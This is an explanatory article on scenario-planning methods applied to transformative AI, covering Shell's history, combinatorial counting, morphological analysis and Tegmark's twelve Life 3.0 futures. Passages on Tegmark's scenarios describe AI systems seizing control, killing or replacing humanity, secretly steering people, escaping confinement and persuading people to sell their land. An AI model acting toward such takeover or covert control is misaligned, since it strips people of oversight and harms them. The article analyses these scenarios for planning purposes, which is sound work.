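# Scenario planning for transformative AI: how large sets of possible futures are listed and narrowed

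## What scenarios are and why the set of possible futures grows so fast

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict well. Planners choose the uncertain factors that matter most to a decision, combine them into descriptions of several different futures, and ask how well their plans would work in each. Armed forces, companies and governments have used the method since the Cold War, and researchers now apply it to advanced AI. According to *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level AI) (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019), a traditional exercise usually produces two to eight scenarios. The same factors can typically be combined into thousands or millions of futures, so much of the work is deciding which ones to drop.

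A scenario describes one possible future, or a path to it, that planners use without offering it as a prediction. Scholars complained for decades that nobody agreed on what the word meant. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) checked this by collecting 77 published definitions and counting the words in them, and found more agreement than the complaints suggested. In their composite definition, a scenario is a plausible story about the future, shaped by forces outside the planners' control, and it belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. Most of the 77 definitions came from the school of practice that developed around the oil company Shell, so some of the agreement probably reflects the sample.

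### Forecasts, scenarios and plausibility

A forecast states what will happen, or how probable it is, and people can score it later. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters had US national product growing by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%, a miss of 3.9 percentage points (Wack, 1985, *Scenarios*). Nobody can score scenarios this way, because a planner who writes one story with a recession and another with steady growth commits to neither. The British government's *Futures Toolkit*, a manual for officials, warns that no single scenario will come true, though parts of several probably will.

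To some extent this is a way of never being wrong, but scenarios are meant to prepare people for things they would otherwise ignore. Whether they do so is an empirical question. Forecasts can serve the same purpose. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend using forecasts of advanced AI as material for building scenarios. They compare this to defence planning, where planners argue about how probable a war is but prepare for it without waiting for agreement.

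Plausibility is also different from probability. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) counts a scenario as plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". The probabilities of a complete list of mutually exclusive futures must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Plausibility has no such limit, so ten incompatible futures can all be plausible even if each is unlikely.

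Shell's planners judged scenarios by plausibility alone and did not assign them probabilities, partly because probabilities presuppose a complete list of outcomes, which nobody looking decades ahead has. Derbyshire (2016), in *Potential surprise theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, adds an argument from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Shackle called a decision crucial if it changes the circumstances in which it is made. Nobody faces such a choice twice, so there is no record of similar cases from which to estimate probabilities. For example, if a country develops a new weapon, its enemies respond with their own, and the original situation is gone. Other schools of scenario planning do assign probabilities, and the dispute is still open.

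### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began with decisions about weapons. After the Second World War, the US Department of Defense had to choose which systems to develop years before it could deploy them, and their value depended partly on what the Soviet Union would build in response. At RAND, which advised the military, Herman Kahn wrote hypothetical stories about how wars might start and escalate. He became known to the public through *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). INFORMS's *Herman Kahn at RAND* recounts that he then left to co-found the Hudson Institute. The word "scenario" came from the humorist Leo Rosten, after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay". Kahn reportedly liked the word because it emphasised making a story more than forecasting.

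Pierre Wack, then a planner at Shell's French company, tried Kahn's approach around 1970. Oil companies in France faced two large uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful, and whether the government would open up an oil market that favoured national firms. Two possible answers to each question gave four scenarios. The result disappointed Wack because writing up each scenario in the detail of a normal plan would have almost quadrupled the work, and combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies.

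The failure led Wack to take an interest in the parts of the future that are already settled, which he called predetermined elements. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows about it can predict that a flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days later. The Shell team looked for predetermined elements in oil by studying the producing countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia, for instance, had enormous reserves but would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to keep raising output. Futures in which supply grew with demand began to look impossible.

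In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios in two families. In the first family, each scenario had a disruption of oil supply and a different response to it. In the second, there was enough oil, and the scenarios were meant to show managers how much they were taking for granted. One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once (Shell's own staff gave each province a 30% chance), producers willing to deplete their reserves for consumers' benefit, and no war or accident while the industry had no spare capacity. Wack later thought that six scenarios had been far too many.

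The Arab oil embargo of autumn 1973 made the method famous. Wack's own account is more modest than the popular story that Shell saw the embargo coming. By his account, the scenarios had put the disruption in 1975, when a price agreement was due for renegotiation, and no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on them. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archive, treats much of the story as myth that Wack and a follower, Peter Schwartz, helped to spread. According to this history, worry about a politically made shortage was already behind Shell's first exercise in 1967, and Shell also used the scenarios to persuade, passing them to British and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the oil producers' organisation. Shell-style planning was never really about predicting the future, according to Harvard Business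 Review (2013). The embargo is weak evidence that scenarios predict events, but somewhat better evidence that close study of what each actor wants can rule out a comfortable future.

### What planners ask of a scenario

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) defines five criteria that recur in the literature. The first four apply to each scenario, and the fifth applies to the set as a whole.

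- Plausible: it can happen, which does not make it likely.
- Internally consistent: its parts fit together. An embargo that stays in force after the cartel behind it has split up fails this test.
- Relevant: it bears on a decision that its audience has to make.
- Challenging: it goes against what the organisation expects.
- Differentiated: the scenarios differ in structure, and are not variations on one base case. Oil at $20 a barrel and oil at $40 a barrel are one story with two prices.

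Plausibility and consistency are not enough to make scenarios useful. Before the 1972 families, Wack's team presented four scenarios that covered a wide range of futures and contained no contradictions, but Shell's managers could not use them. The criteria also conflict, because a board of directors tends to see a future that challenges it as implausible.

The most common way to build a set today is the two-axis method, which has the same structure as Wack's French experiment. In the *Futures Toolkit* version, a group first lists everything driving change in its area and sorts the list by importance and certainty. Drivers that are both important and highly uncertain become the "critical uncertainties", and there should ideally be at least ten. The group names two opposite outcomes for each. It then chooses two axes, which should be independent, and crosses them to make four quadrants, which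 it describes and names. For advanced AI, the axes might be the pace of progress (slow or fast) and control of the most capable systems (a few actors or many). One of the four scenarios would be fast progress with a few actors in control.

The workshop takes only four or five hours, and people remember the result. Wack's objection still applies when the axes are the obvious ones.

### Why transformative AI is a hard case

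Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Convergence Analysis, a research group that began a scenario programme on the subject in 2024, uses a similar comparison and describes an AI scenario as a pathway with both technical and societal parts.

The comparison rests on only two revolutions, which is a very small sample. Convergence Analysis argues that the lack of precedent makes forecasting methods unreliable here. It cites a tournament, with results published in 2023, in which specialists and generalist forecasters with strong track records debated the risk of human extinction from AI for months, but their estimates did not converge. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a similar failure among technical experts. At a 2009 workshop, 13 researchers tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI, but they mostly advocated roadmaps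 that matched their own research and did not agree on one.

The possible speed of AI progress also makes scenario planning difficult. Sarma and colleagues report a large expert survey in which the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the year before. They also report that some leaders of AI companies expect AI to be able to do most economically valuable work within one to four years. Scenario exercises normally look 10 to 20 years ahead. If those leaders are right, a standard exercise has to describe the world after AI reaches that level, and planners may have to revise it before they finish.

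Technical and political uncertainties also affect each other. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, 69 years after the date for the capability, so what machines can do determines rather little of what society does with them. A race between governments can also speed up research, and fast research can decide which government ends up in control. This makes it hard to find the independent axes that the two-axis method calls for. Many choices about AI also look like Shackle's crucial decisions, since rivals respond to them.

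The natural reaction is to add more questions. That has a price.

### Counting the futures

Call each uncertain factor a dimension, and each state it can take a value. A configuration is a choice of one value for every dimension, and the scenario space is the set of all configurations. If there are k dimensions, and the first has n1 values, the second n2, and so on, the size of the space is

N = n1 × n2 × ... × nk

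The number of possible futures multiplies because every value of one dimension can combine with every value of the others. Suppose AI progress is slow or fast; the most capable systems belong to one company, several companies, or governments; and people either keep control of those systems or lose it. That makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 configurations, and each further yes/no question doubles the total.

| Questions | Two answers each | Three answers each |
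| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 32 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 14,348,907 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,486,784,401 |

Twenty yes/no questions, a small number for a subject like AI, give about a million configurations. Spending one minute on each, 40 hours a week, would take more than eight years. The number of paths grows even faster. If ten yes/no questions can have different answers at each of three dates, there are 1,024 × 1,024 × 1,024 possible histories, or just over a billion.

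The two-axis method leaves out most possible futures. If there are ten critical uncertainties with two outcomes each, choosing two as axes leaves eight open, so each quadrant contains 2^8 = 256 configurations. Whoever writes the story for a quadrant picks one of these, usually without explaining why they rejected the other 255.

Abdelwahed and colleagues used explicit rules to narrow a large set of possible futures. They took six countries, which form 15 pairs, and let each pair end up at war or at peace, giving 32,768 combinations. Their program started from the world of 1 January 2021 and searched for chains of events (threats, mobilisations, strikes) that obeyed stated rules about what can follow what. Within five events it reached only eight combinations that included a war. All three wars that broke out among these countries over the next five years appear somewhere in those eight, but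 this is weaker evidence for the method than it may seem, because the work dates from 2026 and its designers knew the outcome. The five-event limit also excluded a combination that occurred in June 2025, when Russia was at war with Ukraine and Iran was at war with the United States. The program reaches that combination only when allowed seven events.

Removing configurations or paths on a stated ground is called pruning. Five grounds are in common use:

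- Contradiction: two values cannot hold together because of what they mean, as when one company controls every advanced system and a rival also controls one (morphological analysis looks for such pairs systematically).
- Causal impossibility: the values do not contradict each other, but no chain of causes leads to them from the present.
- Instability over time: the world described could arise, but it would not last for the period the scenario covers.
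- Low probability: the future is possible, but planners judge it too unlikely to deserve their effort.
- Irrelevance to the decision: the future may well happen, but considering it would not change what anyone chooses to do.

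## Tegmark's twelve scenarios for the next 10,000 years

Some planners narrow the future by hand, with no formal procedure at all. The physicist Max Tegmark (2017), in *Life 3.0*, did this for the very long term. His fifth chapter describes twelve worlds that could follow the race to build human-level AI, and its title gives them 10,000 years to play out. It opens by asking readers what they want:

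1. Should there be superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level?
2. Should humans still exist, or should machines replace them, or should they become cyborgs (part machine) or uploads (minds copied into computers)?
3. Should humans or machines be in control?
4. Should AIs be conscious?
5. Should the aim be to maximise positive experiences, to minimise suffering, or to let this sort itself out?
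6. Should life spread into space?
7. Should civilisation strive for a purpose the reader shares, or is it enough that future life seems content, even if its goals look banal?

### From seven questions to 384 futures

The chapter never counts the futures that these questions allow. But it is possible to reconstruct a count by treating the questions as dimensions:

N = 2 × 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 384

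Two pairs of answers look incompatible. If there is no superintelligence, machines are presumably not in control, which rules out 96 configurations, a quarter of the total. If machines have replaced humans, humans cannot be in control, which rules out another 48. The two groups don't overlap, because machines are in control in the first and humans in the second, so 240 configurations remain.

The rule about replaced humans is true by definition, but the rule about superintelligence is more of a judgement, because fairly ordinary machines might run a society if people let them. One of the twelve scenarios is partly like this, since people connect their brains to a computer network that can temporarily paralyse anyone who seems about to commit a crime.

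The answers could also change over 10,000 years. If each of the ten millennia can have any of the 384 configurations, there are 384^10 possible histories, or about 7 × 10^25. Reading one per second would take more than a hundred million times the age of the universe. Applying the two rules in every millennium cuts the number by a factor of 110, to 240^10 or about 6 × 10^23, which is still far too many to read.

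These numbers depend on how one reads the questions. Tegmark writes "and/or" in his question about humans, and in two of his scenarios humans, cyborgs and uploads live side by side. Allowing any mixture of the three, including none of them, gives eight answers instead of four and doubles the number of combinations from 384 to 768. One of the twelve scenarios, in which humanity destroys itself, fits none of the original 384 because humans have disappeared, nothing has replaced them and nobody is in control.

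### The twelve scenarios

At the end of the chapter, Tegmark sorts his scenarios into three groups. In one group, which has five scenarios, humans and superintelligence coexist. In the *libertarian utopia*, many superintelligences share the Earth with humans, cyborgs and uploads, and respect everyone's property. In the *benevolent dictator* scenario, a single AI runs the world and everyone wears a device that can track, sedate or kill them, but most people are content. The *protector god* is an AI that also looks after humanity, and might, for example, have given Hitler a stroke in the 1930s, but it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. In the *enslaved god* scenario, people confine a superintelligence and use its inventions for good or bad ends. In the *zookeeper* scenario, an AI keeps some humans for much the same reason that people keep pandas.

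In the next four scenarios, something prevents superintelligence. The *gatekeeper* is itself a superintelligence, built to stop anyone from creating another and otherwise to interfere as little as possible. In the *egalitarian utopia*, robots make whatever people ask for, property no longer exists, and people have little incentive to build anything smarter. *1984* is a global surveillance state that bans certain AI research. In *reversion*, a group that controls a superintelligent AI uses it to kill most of humanity, wipe out modern technology and teach the survivors medieval farming. The AI then destroys itself.

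Humanity dies out in the remaining three scenarios. In *conquerors*, AIs kill everyone. In *descendants*, AIs replace humanity gently. Each person raises a lovable robot child, and a one-child policy gradually brings the human population to zero. In *self-destruction*, a war or an engineered disease ends humanity before anyone builds superintelligence.

The chapter includes a table comparing the scenarios' properties. On the first three opening questions, its descriptions give roughly these answers:

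| Scenario | Superintelligence? | Humans? | Who is in control? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian utopia | Yes, many | Yes, with cyborgs and uploads | Machines |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | Yes | Machine |
| Protector god | Yes | Yes | Machine, secretly |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Yes | Humans |
| Zookeeper | Yes | Some | Machine |
| Gatekeeper | Yes, one | Yes, with cyborgs | Humans, except over building a rival |
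| Egalitarian utopia | No | Yes, with cyborgs and uploads | Humans |
| 1984 | No | Yes | A human bureaucracy |
| Reversion | Not any more | About 100 million at first | Humans |
| Conquerors | Yes | No | Machines |
| Descendants | Yes | No | Machines |
| Self-destruction | No | No | Nobody |

The benevolent dictator, protector god and zookeeper scenarios have essentially the same answers to the seven questions. They differ in the human needs the AI tries to meet, which the questions don't cover. Tegmark uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which runs from food and safety at the bottom to meaning at the top. The zookeeper provides for the lowest levels, the dictator adds education and fun, and the protector god aims at meaning and purpose.

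Other scenarios are much broader than their names suggest. "Conquerors" fixes the answers to only the first three questions. The AIs may or may not be conscious, and their civilisation may be admirable or may only make paper clips. With four questions open, the scenario covers 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 of the 384 configurations. Some scenarios divide a single configuration more finely than the questions do, and others combine many, so the twelve are not simply a subset of the 384.

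### How he chose them

Tegmark says that his list is not exhaustive and that he chose it to span the range of possibilities. At the end of the chapter he describes the aim as covering "all the central hopes and fears expressed in the literature". This approach differs from the five grounds for pruning, which are reasons to remove futures from a full set. Tegmark starts with an empty list and needs a reason to add each scenario, usually that somebody has already imagined it.

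Several of the scenarios draw on other people's ideas. The libertarian utopia follows the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, and the descendants scenario comes from Moravec's book *Mind Children*. The egalitarian utopia is the plot of Marshall Brain's novel *Manna* (2003). The protector god resembles the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal for a "Nanny AI", and Tegmark's colleague Anthony Aguirre suggested the gatekeeper. Tegmark uses a slightly stricter standard in the previous chapter, on how human-level AI might arrive. For each scenario there, he knew at least one respected AI researcher who considered it a real possibility, but he does not state such a test for the twelve.

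Because the scenarios span a wide range of outcomes, they are less likely to leave out a reader's favourite hope or worst fear. The range does not show how likely each scenario is, and neither does the number of scenarios in each group. Humanity dies out in three of the twelve, but this does not imply a 25% chance of extinction. If Tegmark had merged the three scenarios in which an AI looks after people into one, the share would have risen to three in ten, though the risk of extinction would be the same.

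Tegmark rules out a few futures. He rejects the film plot in which people fight a superintelligence and win, arguing that with a large enough gap in intelligence there would be no real battle. He notes that humans have driven eight of eleven elephant species extinct. He also rules out a world that gives up technology broadly and voluntarily, because any country that kept developing would gradually become rich and strong enough to take over, much as Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839. He thinks only a global totalitarian state could prevent this, so his scenario about stopping research is *1984*. Finally, he drops the future in which rival groups each control an enslaved superintelligence. He expects that arrangement to be short-lived, since whoever believed they had the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, and he goes on to consider only a single enslaved AI.

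### "Why this may never happen"

The subsection on the libertarian utopia comes closest in the chapter to testing a scenario step by step. Tegmark first asks whether this world could come about. It needs cyborgs and uploads, which either people or superintelligent machines would have to develop. He says most AI researchers expect superhuman AI to come first because it is easier to build, just as aeroplanes came before mechanical birds. Once such machines exist, it is not obvious that anyone would go on to make cyborgs or uploads.

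Tegmark then asks whether this world would last if it did arise. Several superintelligences would have to stay balanced for millennia, without merging or the smartest taking over. They would also have to respect the property of humans, whom they would not need. Kurzweil thinks AIs will respect humans for having created them. Tegmark thinks this wrongly assumes that machines feel gratitude, and adds that even people, who do feel it, happily use birth control to frustrate the "goals" of the DNA that made them.

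Finally, Tegmark argues that humans could lose their land even if their property rights were respected. Very persuasive machines could offer people a life of luxury in exchange for some of it. Communities that had banned land sales to machines might vote to allow them, and even a committed opponent of technology might sell to save a sick child. Birth rates could also fall among people with plenty to entertain them. He thinks this could lead to human extinction within a few millennia.

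These seem like good objections, and they make the libertarian utopia look like a temporary phase rather than a lasting outcome. Tegmark keeps it on the list even though it depends on a balance between several superintelligences, and he drops the world of rival enslaved AIs because such a balance would not hold. He probably keeps the libertarian utopia because well-known futurists have argued for it, and a list meant to span the literature has to include it.

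Elsewhere in the chapter, Tegmark comments more briefly on the stability of other scenarios. The egalitarian utopia may turn into one of the others, since its technology keeps improving and nothing obvious stops it from producing superintelligence. A single enslaved god may escape, or its controllers' goals may become horrible over a few generations. Tegmark notes that the Catholic Church is the only organisation to have lasted two millennia, a fifth of the 10,000 years. He considers *1984* more durable than past dictatorships because surveillance is now much better and the system does not depend on any one leader. Reversion gains humanity more than a thousand years, but he doubts that it could continue indefinitely. For self-destruction, he estimates the cumulative risk of accidental nuclear war over 10,000 years.

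The benevolent dictator and protector god scenarios receive no comparable test. Their sections on downsides cover whether people would like living there (boredom, lost freedom, suffering that the AI could have prevented), not whether the arrangement would last. *Ranking the endgames of AI development*, an online essay, gives a reason to expect it to last. Most plausible superintelligences would have stable values, so rule by one of them would make the quality of human life more stable too. This argument assumes a solution to a problem that Tegmark considers unsolved. In an interview reproduced by Davey (2017) in *Transcript*, he asks how an AI could keep its goals as it becomes smarter, when children lose interest in their Lego as they grow up. If nobody can ensure that an AI keeps its goals, the dictator, protector god and gatekeeper scenarios are all less stable than they seem.

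### Asking what people want

In the interview that Davey published, the interviewer asked Tegmark whether the futures he describes are equally likely. Tegmark did not rank them, and instead talked about dealing with problems in order, starting with lost jobs and autonomous weapons, followed by safeguards for human-level AI. He also argued that a low probability is no reason to ignore advanced AI, since people insure their homes against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening.

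In the book, Tegmark avoids asking "what will happen". He calls it a trick question because people will build the AI and can therefore influence the result. Just wondering what will happen would make sense if aliens with far better technology were about to land, but with AI, he thinks people should ask which future they want. In interviews he compares public discussion of the future, with its dystopian films, to a student who has no career plan and, when asked about one, replies that she might get cancer or be run over.

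This purpose is reasonable and explains why Tegmark would give an unlikely world as much space as a likely one. He said in Science Friday's *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017) that he thought stopping technology was impossible, yet two of the twelve scenarios are about stopping it. But what people want is hard to separate from what can last. Someone who prefers the libertarian utopia because humans keep their land should probably care that, by Tegmark's own account, humans may lose it within a few thousand years.

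The book invites readers to write down their answers to the seven questions, read the chapter and see whether they have changed their minds. They could also compare answers online. Tegmark (2017) published charts of the first 14,866 people's answers in *Superintelligence survey* and promised regular updates. The survey asked when AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good, whether there should be superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what civilisation should strive for, whether life should spread into space, and which of the twelve futures people preferred.

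People chose whether to take the survey, and it was attached to a book about AI, so its results are weak evidence of public opinion. For a quick description of the scenarios, the survey page sent people to *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that Tegmark co-founded and leads. The summary gives each scenario a sentence or two and leaves out the doubts about stability. Anyone who relied on it would have read that property rights keep the peace in the libertarian utopia, but not why those rights might fail.

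Tegmark found no consensus about the scenarios among his friends and colleagues, and people who liked a scenario usually disliked something about it. In his TED talk *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, he mentions people who want machines alone to be in charge. A later poll of US adults, the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years and that two-thirds thought advanced AI was likely to cause significant harm to humanity without proper safeguards. These figures measure expectations and worry, not which long-term future people would choose.

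### Criticism of the set

Kirkus Reviews called the book expert but "often wildly speculative". This is fair, but it would apply to almost anything written about the next 10,000 years. Jordan argues more specifically, in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0*, that sorting everything into neat boxes makes difficult material easier to digest but limits the scope of the project. The scenarios give this some support, because much of what distinguishes one from another can exist in different places within a single world. The benevolent dictator, for example, divides the Earth into sectors, including one with no local rules and another where people can live off the land as their ancestors did. The libertarian utopia has zones where people have banned human-level machines.

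Another objection is that the list does not help anyone choose. Prometheus Root's online review, *Life 3.0*, compares the chapter to a menu, which encourages browsing more than commitment, and notes that Tegmark treats the scenarios with roughly equal care and does not rank them. Tegmark partly anticipated both objections. He concedes in the chapter that the list is incomplete and that many of the scenarios lack detail, and he said in the interview with Davey that he did not claim to have the answers and should not.

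A list of AI futures need not have twelve entries. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online map of AI futures, has 26, arranged by how much control humans keep and how well life goes, with eight routes to an AI takeover as an optional layer. Its makers find it revealing that most of the 26 involve giving up control, but that proportion depends on which futures they chose to draw separately, as does the number of extinctions among Tegmark's twelve.

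The list also lacks a clear place for the future that Tegmark's own institute now supports. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* backs a future in which superintelligence is banned but developers continue to build controllable AI tools for purposes such as health, energy and education. The nearest match among the twelve is *1984*, but few supporters of a ban want a surveillance state. Tegmark argued in 2017 that only a totalitarian state could hold back technology, but he meant technology broadly, so his argument does not directly rule out a ban on one kind of AI. The same worry still applies, since a country that secretly broke the ban might gain a decisive advantage. Whether a ban could last would depend largely on how well other countries could detect violations, which is not among the seven questions.

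## Listing every combination and striking out contradictions

In morphological analysis, planners list every configuration that their dimensions allow, then remove the ones that contain a contradictory pair of values. Tegmark instead started with an empty list and added worlds that other people had imagined. Morphological analysis takes more work, but it leaves a record of which futures the planners removed and why, so anyone who disagrees with a removal can reverse it.

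Morphology is the study of form, and it has versions in anatomy, geology and linguistics. The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky turned it into a general method for breaking down problems. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) dates his work on the method to the late 1940s at the California Institute of Technology and describes later uses from engineering design to creative writing.

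### How the method works

The planners first state the problem as precisely as they can. They then choose the dimensions and give each one a short list of values, which should cover the possibilities and ideally not overlap. Next, in the cross-consistency assessment, they check whether each pair of values from different dimensions can hold together. Finally, they remove, usually with a computer, every configuration that contains a pair that failed this check.

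Suppose the planners in the earlier example with 12 configurations decide that slow progress and losing control cannot occur together. That pair appears in three configurations, one for each kind of owner (one company, several companies or governments), so nine remain.

More generally, if two dimensions have n1 and n2 values, forbidding one pair of values removes N / (n1 × n2) of the N configurations. Later pairs remove fewer, because earlier pairs have already removed some of the configurations that contain them.

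The method saves labour because there are usually far fewer pairs than configurations. With k dimensions of n values each:

configurations = n^k

pairs = n² × k(k − 1) / 2

As planners add dimensions, the number of configurations grows exponentially, while the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of k. In *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, Ritchey (2015) gives an example with nine dimensions of four values each, which produce 262,144 configurations but only 576 pairs. Checking pairs saves no work on a very small problem. The 12 configurations above involve 16 pairs, so reading the configurations would be quicker.

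Tom Ritchey, who founded the Swedish Morphological Society and has written much of the modern literature on the method, recommends that an outside facilitator with no stake in the problem put each question to a working group. He also advises the group to write down its reasons straight away, since people forget them and clients will ask. The first attempt usually goes badly because the members understand the dimensions differently. They then have to redefine some dimensions and start again, which Ritchey regards as one of the main benefits of the method.

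If a value is incompatible with every value of another dimension, all configurations that contain it disappear, so the group has to add an option such as "none of the above". A less obvious mistake is to forbid a pair of values that affect each other only through a third dimension. Suppose progress can be slow, medium or fast, a chip shortage rules out fast progress, and slow progress rules out an arms race. Someone may then feel that a chip shortage and an arms race don't go together and forbid that pair too. This would wrongly remove the future with a shortage, medium progress and an arms race, which neither of the original rules excludes. Ritchey finds that beginners often make this mistake because they look for incompatibilities between every two dimensions.

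### Three reasons to forbid a pair

Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative constraints. His example of a logical constraint comes from a model of Swedish bomb shelter policy in the 1990s, in which one dimension was where to build shelters and another was the aim of the policy. Building "only in the largest cities" contradicts the aim of giving everyone in Sweden shelters of the same quality, regardless of any evidence about bombs or cities.

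Empirical constraints depend on what people know about the world. In a study of disaster planning in Japan, the group ruled out preventing earthquakes. Ritchey says this cannot be done "yet", though good building codes can reduce the damage. He also lets groups forbid pairs they consider very improbable, which is a much weaker claim than calling them impossible.

Normative constraints are about what people should do. Swedish fire chiefs, working on a model of how well rescue services were prepared for chemical accidents, said it was possible to give specialised equipment to stations without trained staff. They ruled out this combination because it would waste expensive equipment. Other normative constraints are ethical. An education ministry in Asia, for example, had to decide for which purposes, if any, schools could acceptably judge pupils' moral values.

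The final count doesn't show why a pair was forbidden, but the different reasons justify different conclusions. A logical contradiction holds as long as the definitions stay the same. Empirical contradictions, which in Ritchey's broad sense include both causal impossibility and low probability, can stop being true over time. A normative constraint makes sense when the planners control the outcome, as the fire chiefs did, but it is a bad reason to drop a scenario about what other people might do. A rival government can easily do something the planners consider foolish or wrong. Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, says that groups should use normative constraints with care and label them clearly.

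The group checks only whether two values can coexist, not whether one causes the other. Cross-impact balance instead keeps only configurations whose values support one another, given the stated influences between them.

According to Ritchey, the pair judgements typically remove between 90% and 99% of the configurations. They often remove fewer in models of the distant future, because it is hard to be confident that something could not happen over such a long time. This is a drawback in planning for transformative AI, because the method narrows the set least when planners are most uncertain.

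### What the pairs miss

Three values can be incompatible even when each pair of them is compatible. *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (Kempf, 2015) illustrates this with four friends planning a holiday. Six dimensions (length, type of trip, distance, transport, accommodation and cost) give 16,200 possible holidays and 397 pairs of values. Kempf judged 43 of the pairs inconsistent, such as taking a plane for a trip of less than a day, which left 4,641 holidays.

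One of the remaining combinations was a stay of a week or more in an all-inclusive hotel for less than €500 per person. Any two of these values are compatible, since a weekend in such a hotel can cost less than €500, a long camping trip can too, and many people spend a week in all-inclusive hotels. The values conflict only when all three are combined.

Kempf shows that judging triples as well, and then groups of four and five, is rarely worth the effort. After the pair judgements, there were still 1,958 triples, 5,645 groups of four and 8,152 groups of five to consider, and judging them all would have taken more work than reading the 4,641 holidays. Kempf instead picked the trios of dimensions that seemed likely to interact, mainly ones involving cost, and judged only the 678 triples that these produced. Striking out 144 of them reduced the list to 1,786 holidays.

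Russell Rhyne's variant of the method, field anomaly relaxation, deals with the problem more directly. Planners first sketch how the future might unfold, then choose dimensions and values (Rhyne's terms are "sectors" and "factors") and strike out impossible pairs in the usual way. They then read each surviving configuration as a whole and drop any that doesn't make sense. Finally, they arrange the rest on a tree whose branches show how one state of the world could turn into another. The tree matters because a world can be free of contradictions and still be impossible to reach from the present.

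Reading whole configurations is practical only if few are left. Kempf mentions a case in which Rhyne's pair judgements cut 189,000 configurations to fewer than 100. Duczynski's *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures* describes a harder case at the headquarters of Australia's special operations forces. The planning group identified more than 60 drivers of change outside the organisation's control and merged them into seven dimensions, such as political will, regional stability and technology. These gave 14,400 configurations. Rhyne had written that the pair judgements normally remove about 999 in every 1,000. That would have left about 14, but the group still had 403.

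The group then merged configurations that differed by only one step on no more than three of the seven dimensions, which left 46. Members put these on sticky notes and moved them around a wall until they agreed on a tree. The tree led to five future worlds and eventually 20 written scenarios.

The group forbade a pair when it judged that the futures containing it could not happen, but merged two configurations when it judged only that the difference between them did not matter much. Duczynski accepts that merging configurations risked diluting the exercise, but considers it no worse than merging the 60 drivers at the start. Merging is just as important in scenario sets about AI.

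### Fifteen million combinations and a survey

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to the risks of advanced AI. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey worked at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The paper's dimensions include how quickly AI reaches and passes human level, how widely it spreads, who develops it first and in which region, how countries and companies compete, and how strong international governance is.

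An earlier design had 13 dimensions and 43 values. Nine of the dimensions had three values and four had four, giving 3^9 × 4^4 = 5,038,848 configurations but only 852 pairs. The published version has 14 dimensions. The paper puts the number of values at 47, but its tables list 46, and its own calculation also implies 46:

4^4 × 3^10 = 15,116,544

Adding one dimension with three values tripled the number of configurations but raised the number of pairs by only 129, to 981. Cross-consistency assessment should be most useful for problems like this.

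Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead of asking a working group to judge the pairs. The respondents came from AI companies, universities, defence and intelligence organisations, and online forums about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). They rated each value separately, both for how likely it was and for how much it would affect society and security. The team received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge.

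Respondents rated impact and likelihood on a scale from 0 to 1. The values they rated highest for impact included a fast takeoff, in which human-level AI becomes superintelligent within minutes to days (0.88), an AI arms race (0.86) and AI systems that seek influence (0.84). They thought the first advanced AI would most likely come from the United States or Europe (0.78). They rated the likelihood of a fast takeoff at only 0.45, and that of advanced AI staying within one laboratory or government programme at 0.38. Kilian and colleagues interpret these ratings as a move away from the older view that a single group would suddenly build a superintelligence.

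The likelihood ratings are closer to judgements of plausibility, although the paper sometimes writes them as percentages. For example, it rates the arrival of high-level AI at 0.42 for under 20 years, 0.66 for 20 to 40 years and 0.43 for more than 40 years. These options exclude one another, but their ratings add up to 1.51, so the ratings cannot be probabilities.

The study then scored each pair of values by averaging their separate ratings. Human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff had 0.55, so the pair received 0.53. This seems to be the weakest part of the study, because an average doesn't measure whether two values are compatible. "Low capability", which means that AI hardly improves, contradicts a fast takeoff by definition, but the pair's average is 0.36. That is almost as high as the 0.38 for a slow transition and a wait of more than 40 years, which fit together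 naturally.

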